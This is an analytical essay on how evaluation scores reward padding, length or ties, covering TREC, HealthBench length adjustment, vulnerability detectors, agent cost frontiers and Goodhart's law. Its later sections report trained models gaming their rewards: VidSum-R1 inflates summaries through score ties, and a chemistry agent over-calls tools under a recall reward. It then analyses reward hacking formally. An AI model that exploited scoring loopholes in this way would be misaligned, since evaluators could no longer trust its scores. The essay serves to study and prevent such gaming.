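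The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, faced this problem in 2003 with questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" Assessors listed the facts that a good answer might contain and marked some as vital. They could not reliably count all the facts in an answer, so ordinary precision was impractical. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, describes a substitute based on length:

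- Recall is the share of vital facts that the answer contains.
- The allowance is 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed fact in the answer, vital or not.
- Precision is 1 if the answer fits within the allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by the answer's length.

TREC combined precision and recall as Fβ with β = 5, which strongly favors recall. Suppose a question has six vital facts. The long answer below contains one more of them than the short answer but is almost seven times as long.

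| Answer | Vital facts | Other listed facts | Characters | Recall | Precision | Fβ, β = 5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 2 | 600 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Long | 5 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

Researchers at the company BBN showed how much this mattered in *TREC2003 QA at BBN* (Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel, 2003). For each question, their baseline went through the top 1,000 documents and copied out sentences that mentioned the person or thing being asked about. It skipped a sentence if more than 70% of its words had already appeared, and stopped at about 4,000 characters.

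NIST's assessors gave this baseline a score of 0.49. It beat every official run except BBN's three, which scored 0.520, 0.521 and 0.555. The median run scored 0.192, according to *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, 2004). The paper also cites an analysis by Voorhees, which found that scores had to differ by at least 0.1 for the difference to be statistically significant, so even BBN's best run was not clearly better than the baseline.

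The baseline used a search engine and looked for the right name, but it made almost no attempt to judge which sentences were informative. Xu and colleagues suggest that either the field was immature or the long answers had "fooled" the score. Their analysis supports the second explanation. Perfect precision on every question would have raised their best run's score only from 0.555 to 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797.

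Hildebrandt and colleagues recalculated the scores with different values of β. Their system's answers averaged 620 characters, compared with 2,059 for BBN's best run. With β = 5, their system scored 0.309, far below the baseline, but with β = 1 it clearly beat the baseline and roughly tied with BBN's best run. The length allowance could therefore penalize padding, but setting β to 5 removed most of the penalty.

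### How current benchmarks adjust for length

Chatbot benchmarks often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Capping answer length is a simple way to limit padding. *ResearchQA* (2025) asks for answers of at most 250 words to scholarly questions. Without that limit, coverage rose with length up to about 2,000 words, then leveled off at 85% for one research system and 79% for another.

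OpenAI instead adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, its benchmark for health conversations. It ran several models at different levels of wordiness, estimated how much the score rose with length, and used that slope as the penalty. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. On the main benchmark, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. These figures come from a table in the company's 2026 report on GPT-5.5.

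| Model | Average characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. It also reverses a comparison in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). On HealthBench Hard, a harder version with a larger penalty, KMed-31B's adjusted score is 25.3 and GPT-5.6-sol's is 41.2. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, so their unadjusted scores must have been about 42 and 39.

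A score that rewards short answers can also reward empty ones. Under the formula in the KMed report, an empty answer that earned no rubric points would still get 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, because it is 2,000 characters below the reference length. Applying the penalty only above 2,000 characters would prevent this.

Developers have already adapted to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose designers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which cut its average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. In their data, answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters had an average rubric score only 0.03 higher than answers of 2,000 to 3,000. The version of HealthBench they used deducted about 0.06 for 2,000 extra characters, more than the longer answers gained. If the shorter answers serve doctors as well as the longer ones, the penalty worked as intended.

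Separating padding from useful content is harder. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated a length penalty by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers. Asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so the penalty also removes credit for useful additions. The paper presents the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity check, because the penalty was estimated from two models and applied to all ten.

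Evidence also suggests that rubric graders don't reward length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two groups of answer sets had nearly equal average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, although their answers averaged about 230 and 520 characters respectively. The longer answers to a question probably scored higher because they met more criteria. All these answers were short, so the result doesn't rule out gains from listing every possibility over several pages.

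Readers can judge whether the score is adjusted too much or too little for length if a report gives the unadjusted score, the average length and the adjusted score, as OpenAI's does. A fixed word limit is easier to interpret when users have a known amount of time to read.

### Detectors that flag everything

Researchers also test whether language models can find security flaws in code. If half of the samples in a test are vulnerable, a detector that flags every sample has an F1 of 0.667, and one that guesses by coin flip has an F1 of about 0.5.

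*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested 13 models on 400 vulnerable functions, each paired with its repaired version. When the models saw only the function, most had an F1 between 0.5 and 0.6 and an accuracy between 0.50 and 0.55. They would therefore have had a higher F1 by flagging every function as vulnerable.

The accuracy figures are a better indication of skill. On a balanced test, informedness is twice the accuracy, minus 1, so most models had an informedness between 0 and 0.10, at or just above chance.

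The choice of baseline can hide this problem. *Security Vulnerability Detection with Multitask Self-Instructed Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a coin-flip detector as a baseline for its F1 scores. That is better than no baseline, but a detector that flags every sample would score higher. The difference is small when flaws are rare (0.18 against 0.17 if 10% of samples are vulnerable) and large on a balanced test.

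A better remedy is to score whole pairs, giving a detector credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. A detector that flags everything then scores zero. One that flags each function at random with probability q gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right on average, which is at most 25%. In the study of 13 models, DeepSeek-R1 had the best result, at 37%.

Pair accuracy can also fall far below the 25% expected from coin flips. The best of the four models in *From Lab to Reality* (2025) scored 5.75%. The two versions of a function are often nearly identical, so a model may give both the same label and get the pair wrong. Independent coin flips give different labels half the time, so they can score higher without any skill. To separate skill from this effect, evaluators can subtract the share of pairs labeled the wrong way round from the share labeled correctly, and the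 difference equals informedness.

### Adding cost to agent rankings

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing errors. An agent that can test its own work can raise its accuracy by retrying. If it succeeds on 30% of attempts and is allowed up to ten attempts per task, it solves 97% of tasks. It stops when it succeeds, so it makes 3.2 attempts per task on average. A ranking by accuracy alone would show the improvement from 30% to 97% but not the threefold increase in attempts.

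Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that evaluations should report both accuracy and cost. They ran coding agents five times each on the 164 problems of the HumanEval benchmark and plotted accuracy against the cost of using the models. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is cheaper and at least as accurate, or more accurate at the same cost.

Some agents on the frontier are poor choices, because a user can solve more tasks for the same money by dividing them between two other agents. Suppose agent A solves 80% of tasks at $1 each, agent B solves 90% at $10, and agent C solves 83% at $7. C is on the frontier, but a user who sends a third of the tasks to A and the rest to B also pays an average of $7 per task and solves about 87%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw the frontier through the best mixtures.

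The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applies this approach to many benchmarks, listing each agent's accuracy and cost and marking the agents on the frontier. Adding cost replaces a single winner with a set of candidates for different budgets. An agent that ranks second in accuracy is off the frontier if the first-ranked agent is cheaper. However, the leaderboard lists the accuracy of each agent's best run, which favors agents with more runs, as with the best of several random detectors described earlier.

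Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, examined how reliable these frontiers are, using 58,197 results from seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks. Each step along a frontier leads to a more expensive agent that appears to be more accurate. For 27 of the 35 steps, the data were too limited to show a difference in accuracy, so a buyer who took one of them might pay more for no improvement.

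The costs were also uncertain. Some reported costs differed by a factor of up to 11.7 from estimates based on token counts and standard prices. An error that large could easily move an agent on or off the frontier. Publishing token counts beside dollar costs lets readers recalculate the frontier when prices change.

Running every agent on every task is expensive, so Srinivasan also tested cheaper ways to choose one. Successive halving first tests all the agents on a few tasks, then drops the weaker agents and spends the remaining budget on the rest. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, it met the study's target for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of full testing. That figure assumes the evaluator knows in advance what each task will cost.

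## Training on the score, and Goodhart's law

Goulas and colleagues trained VidSum-R1, a model that shortens videos, partly on the F1 score of the VideoXum benchmark. VideoXum limits summaries to 15% of a video, but its code keeps every frame that ties at the cutoff. During training, the model learned to give many frames the same score, and its summaries grew to 41% of the video on average. Goulas and colleagues also trained a version with a limit that held even when frames tied. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the F1 gain came with longer summaries.

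### How ties get around the limit

VidSum-R1 takes in one frame per second and writes a list of time intervals, each with an importance score from 0 to 1. Every frame gets the score of its interval. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *VideoXum* (2023), describes a summary as the top 15% of frames. The benchmark's code selects them in three steps:

1. Sort the frames by score.
2. Take the score of the first frame past the 15% mark as the cutoff. In a 100-frame video, this is the 16th frame.
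3. Select every frame that scores at least as high as the cutoff.

If all the scores differ, the summary has 16 frames. If 40 frames share the top score of 0.8, the cutoff is 0.8 and the summary has 40 frames. If every frame has the same score, the summary is the whole video.

Longer summaries often get a higher F1 on this benchmark. Adding frames raises F1 when the share of them that match the reference summary is more than half the current F1. People disagree so much about what belongs in a summary that 0.30 is a good F1 here, and at that score the share only has to exceed 15%. The reference summaries fill about 17% of a video, so even adding frames at random raises F1 on average.

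The reward in training was

reward = 0.5 × F1 − mean squared error

The error term compares each frame's predicted score with the share of ten human annotators who put that frame in their summaries. It only weakly discourages ties between frames of different importance. Suppose 40 frames in a 100-frame video have true scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, and the model gives them all 0.4. This adds about 0.0013 to the error. If the longer summary raises F1 by 0.025, the reward rises by 0.0125, about nine times the added error.

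The model can learn to exploit the rule without understanding it. In each round of training, it writes four responses per video, and the training method makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a response happens to contain more ties and gets a higher F1 as a result, training reinforces the ties.

### How much of the gain came from length

Goulas and colleagues trained an existing video model to imitate the human scores, then trained it further on the reward. They made two versions, one with the reward's F1 computed under the benchmark's original rule and one with it computed under a strict rule that never selects more than 15% of the frames (rounded up), however many tie. The table shows all four models' scores under the original rule. The values in its fourth column are approximate because they come from applying the chance curve to the average selected share.

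| Model | F1 | Share selected | F1 of a random selection that size | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.0% | 78.7% | 28% | 0.054 |
| Imitation only | 25.9% | 24.4% | 20% | 0.172 |
| Reward with original rule | 32.3% | 41.2% | 24% | 0.277 |
| Reward with strict rule | 29.8% | 25.5% | 20% | 0.255 |

Kendall's τ is the rank correlation between the model's frame scores and the human ones.

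The untrained model did no better than a random selection of the same size. It gave so many frames the same score that its summaries covered most of each video, so it beat the imitation model on F1, although the imitation model's τ was three times as high. *VideoXum* also reports an untrained model, which had a τ of 0.008 and an F1 of only 16.1%, almost exactly what a random 15% selection scores. That model probably gave few frames the same score.

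Training under the original rule raised F1 by 6.4 points over the imitation model and increased the selected share from 24.4% to 41.2%. Training under the strict rule raised F1 by 3.9 points and left the share almost unchanged. More than half of the original rule's F1 gain was therefore possible without longer summaries.

Goulas and colleagues scored both versions under the strict rule. The version trained under that rule got 26.4% and the one trained under the original rule got 24.9%, so each version outscored the other under the rule it was trained on.

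The summaries grew because, after training on the reward, the model often gave neighboring intervals the same score. It still divided the video finely, writing about 50 intervals per minute both before and after training. For the trained model, raising the budget from 15% to 50% barely changed the F1, presumably because tied frames had already filled much of the extra budget.

### Evidence of real improvement

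On the Mr. HiSum benchmark, ties cannot lengthen a summary, because the solver limits every summary to 15% of the video's length. Summaries took up 14.7% of the video both before and after training on the reward, while F1 rose from 49.4% to 62.4%. Training on F1 can therefore improve a selector when the length limit is enforced.

Constant scores get 56.5% on this benchmark, which makes that 13-point gain less impressive. The imitation model started 7.1 points below this baseline, and the final model ended 5.9 points above it. The gain was also largest at the 15% budget used in training, so the model may have partly adapted to the solver. But τ rose from 0.214 to 0.357, which suggests the model also got better at judging which frames matter.

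On VideoXum, the version trained under the original rule had higher rank correlations than the strict version, with a τ of 0.277 against 0.255 and a Spearman correlation of 0.324 against 0.297. Goulas and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain the gains, because these correlations compare frame scores before selection.

This is a good argument, but ties can affect the correlations too. With ten annotators, a frame's human score can take only eleven values, so many frames tie in the reference. Suppose the human scores for four frames are 1, 1, 0 and 0. A model that scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 separates the important frames from the others perfectly, but the usual tie-adjusted version of τ is only 0.82. If the model scores them 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, τ is 1. A model can therefore raise its correlation by giving equal scores to frames that tie in the reference, without separating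 important frames from unimportant ones any better.

The F1 reward did not cause all the excess length. The imitation model selected 24% of the frames before any training on F1, probably because it had learned to copy human scores with many ties.

Goulas and colleagues trained each version once. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test videos but not for differences between training runs, so the 1.5-point gap under the strict rule could change or disappear in another run. The increase in the selected share is stronger evidence of an effect because it is much larger and follows directly from the reward.

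### Different budgets in the same results table

VidSum-R1's 32.3% is the highest F1 in the paper's comparison on VideoXum, 0.2 points above the best earlier result. But the methods compared had different budgets. The earlier methods limited to a 15% budget score below select-all, as the section on chance levels showed, while some methods with higher scores had a larger budget or none.

| Method | Budget | F1 | Kendall's τ |
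|---|---|---|---|
| VTSUM-BLIP | 15%, plus ties | 23.5% | 0.196 |
| V2Xum-LLaMA (7B) | None | 29.0% | 0.204 |
| LGRLN | About 62% in the released code | 32.1% | 0.198 |
| Select-all | None | 29.2% | 0 |

The three trained methods have nearly the same τ, but their F1 scores differ by up to 8.6 points. A random selection would get an F1 of about 16% with VTSUM-BLIP's budget and 27% with LGRLN's, so VTSUM-BLIP is further above chance despite its lower F1. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the F1 scores are not directly comparable and treat the rank correlations as the main result.

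An evaluator who took the prevalence from the original paper would also set the select-all baseline about five points too low. *VideoXum* reports that human summaries average 13.6% of a video's length, and at that prevalence select-all would score about 24%. Goulas and colleagues calculated 29.2%, which implies a prevalence of 17%. They used a subset of the videos and one frame per second, so a clip that covers part of a second may count as a full frame.

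The evaluation code for SD-MVSum, an earlier summarization method, gives an F1 of zero to any summary longer than 25% of the video. Goulas and colleagues did not adopt this cutoff because one extra frame could reduce the score to zero. A model trained on F1 could also still use up to 25% of the video without penalty. The strict rule avoids both problems.

### When a precision penalty is enough

Over-selection in training is often easier to prevent. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a language model to answer chemistry questions by calling tools such as databases and property calculators. One of the rewards they tried was recall, the share of the required tools that the model called. The model learned to overuse the tools, reaching 98% recall but only 20% precision, so about four out of five calls were unnecessary. Adding precision to the reward stopped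 this behavior.

F1 worked as a reward here because the required tools were rare. The full collection has 137 tools and a question needs about three calls, so an arbitrary extra call is almost always wrong. If a model already has an F1 of 0.9, an extra call raises it only when the call has at least a 45% chance of being right. On VideoXum, the threshold is about 15%, and nearly any frame has at least that chance of being right. Whether an F1 reward discourages padding therefore depends on how common correct items are and how high an F1 is achievable.

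A precision penalty can also be present but too small. *A²Search* (2025) describes a system that answers questions with one or more correct answers. If at least one of its answers is right, the reward is

1 − α(1 − F1)

If none is right, the reward is 0.1. When α was small, the trained model learned to list many answers. A simple example shows why. Suppose a question has one correct answer, a single guess is right 50% of the time, and a list of ten guesses contains the right answer 70% of the time. The single guess has an expected reward of 0.55. When the list contains the right answer, its F1 is 0.18, so its expected reward depends on α:

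| α | Expected reward for one guess | Expected reward for ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

The system's developers used α = 0.4. At that value, one guess is the better choice in this example, but listing would again be the better choice if a longer list were much more likely to contain the answer.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The better-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits this wording to a 1997 work by Strathern.

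*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more narrowly. Someone can observe only a proxy for their goal, and optimizing the proxy causes the statistical relationship between the two to collapse. Uniform sampling did well on F1 in the PREFAB study, and random detectors did well under point adjustment, but these results don't meet the definition because nobody had trained either method to score well. They show that the measures were weak before anyone optimized them. VidSum-R1 shows what happened when training optimized a measure with such a weakness.

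Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

**Regressional** Goodhart happens because a proxy contains noise. Picking the highest score also picks favorable noise, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. If skill and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a selector that scores 10 points above average has an expected skill only 5 points above average. The random detectors in the section on scoring rules are an extreme case, because taking the best of 41 tries gave them high scores even though they had no skill.

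**Extremal** Goodhart happens when optimization moves a system into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal variant fits VidSum-R1 best. Among summaries that each fill 15% of a video, a higher F1 means a better choice of frames. Training produced summaries that filled 41%, and a higher F1 can then also come from greater length.

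**Causal** Goodhart happens when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length predicts quality, but choosing answers for their length does not make them more informative. Causal Goodhart also includes changing the metric directly. Ties on VideoXum partly fit this variant because they can raise F1 without adding information about the video.

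**Adversarial** Goodhart involves someone with different goals, such as a developer who knows how a benchmark works and pads a system's output to win. In one subtype, an incentive makes an agent pursue the metric, and the agent's own optimization then causes an extremal effect. Training on a reward resembles this subtype, but nothing in the results suggests that VidSum-R1 had a goal of its own or represented the tie rule. Random variation and reinforcement are enough to explain what it did.

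Optimizing a proxy too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law. They prove that harm is more likely when the proxy and the goal often differ by extreme amounts. VidSum-R1 doesn't fit neatly into either form. If the goal is a good 15% summary, training under the original rule was worse than training under the strict one, but the rank correlations favor the original rule.

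### What happens to qualities the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a model in which a person values several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up another.

They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

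In a selection task, recall is such a proxy, and it omits the time a user saves. Training only on recall never rewards a selector for leaving anything out, so the time saved should fall toward zero. The chemistry agent trained on recall behaved much as predicted.

F1 fits the theorem less well because its precision term penalizes over-selection. F1 rewarded VidSum-R1 for exceeding the 15% limit, but this penalty probably explains why the model stopped at 41% of the frames instead of taking all of them. Estimating roughly from the average scores, 13% of the frames it left out belonged to the reference. Adding those frames would have raised F1 only if that share were above 16%, so selecting every frame would have lowered F1 to 29.2%.

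An omitted attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. Their model guarantees harm only under two conditions:

- Changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains in the others.

The first condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and some further technical assumptions are met. In the paper's example, a recommendation system optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being. The total value rises at first and later falls below where it started.

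Whether a selector meets the second condition depends on its user. A selector that saves no time is useless to someone who wants a short summary, but a reviewer who must not miss a single event might accept it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. A strict budget holds the selected share constant in this way. The other is to revise the proxy regularly. They prove that this guarantees improvement if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most, the optimizer wastes no resources, and the changes between revisions are small. For a selector in training, the practical equivalent is to check the selected share regularly and change the reward if it starts to grow.

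### When a score can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy could ever mislead an optimizer. They compare policies, meaning ways of behaving, by the average reward J that each one earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

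Moving from A to B improves the score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

The two versions of VidSum-R1 are such a pair if the true goal is F1 under the strict limit. The original version has a higher benchmark F1 than the strict version (32.3% versus 29.8%) but a lower strict F1 (24.9% versus 26.4%).

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms together. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never improve its score by doing something the owner likes less. An incomplete proxy can therefore be unhackable, but a small change can make it hackable.

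Their main theorem, however, is that if a system can choose among all policies, including random mixtures, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or have no effect because one of the two rewards is constant. If the system can choose only from a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

This supports fixing the budget. On a single recording, F1 and R − q (the share of events found minus the share selected) rank all selections of the same size in the same order, so among them neither measure can be hacked with respect to the other. If the size can vary, selecting everything can beat a careful selector on F1 while scoring zero on R − q.

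The definition is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". An optimizer may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree. Their paper cites an earlier study that built flawed rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition of an unhackable proxy is too restrictive and that a definition needs a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting criterion. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. The proxy can then be hacked if the policy that scores highest on it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

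Compared with the imitation model, VidSum-R1 agrees more closely with human frame scores (τ rose from 0.172 to 0.277) but saves viewers less time, because the share of frames they could skip fell from 76% to 59%. Whether the model improved depends on which of these counts as the true reward, so evaluators who want to call a result reward hacking have to say what the system should have achieved.

### Gameable and gamed

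A measure can have a loophole that nobody has exploited. *Object-Proposal Evaluation Protocol is 'Gameable'* (Chavali, Agrawal and colleagues, 2015) tested separately whether the protocol could be gamed and whether anyone had gamed it.

An object-proposal method marks regions of an image that may contain an object of any kind. Researchers usually scored these methods by recall on PASCAL VOC, a dataset whose annotators had marked objects from only 20 categories. A method got no credit for finding a lamp or a plate, and each such proposal counted toward the limit on how many it could make.

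Chavali and colleagues built a deliberately "fraudulent" method from 20 detectors, one for each annotated category. It clearly beat every existing method. With 10 proposals per image, it matched the score that EdgeBoxes, a leading method, reached with 50. Comparing methods at equal numbers of proposals and measuring efficiency would not have exposed it, because it found more of the annotated objects with fewer proposals.

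They then marked objects from 60 more categories in the same images, which roughly doubled the number of marked objects. On the new categories alone, the fraudulent method had the largest drop. On all 80 categories, it still scored slightly higher than the others because its advantage on the original 20 was so large. Adding missing labels therefore reduced the problem, but the overall average still partly hid it.

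The existing methods also did worse on the new categories. Chavali and colleagues suggested that this was because the new objects tended to be smaller, but they could not rule out that design choices had favored the original categories. Although the protocol could be gamed, they concluded that none of the existing methods seemed biased and that most generalized well to other datasets.

Chavali and colleagues also devised a test that needs fewer labels. They train a method on 10 categories, then on more, up to 60, and measure its recall on the same set of images each time. Recall should keep rising if the method learns specific categories, but change little if it is category-independent. The detector-based method improved much more than Objectness, an existing method that also learns from examples. The training set also grew, but only modestly, so they attribute most of the improvement to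 learning specific categories.

The *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (2026) gives a similar demonstration, from a competition to extract one speaker's voice from a recording. Several entries had scored above 3.5 on DNSMOS, a neural network that estimates how listeners would rate speech quality. The MERL team worried that systems could learn to raise this score without necessarily improving the speech, so they optimized individual recordings directly for combinations of the competition's metrics. This kind of optimization can show how far training on a metric could raise its score, but not how the other teams got theirs.
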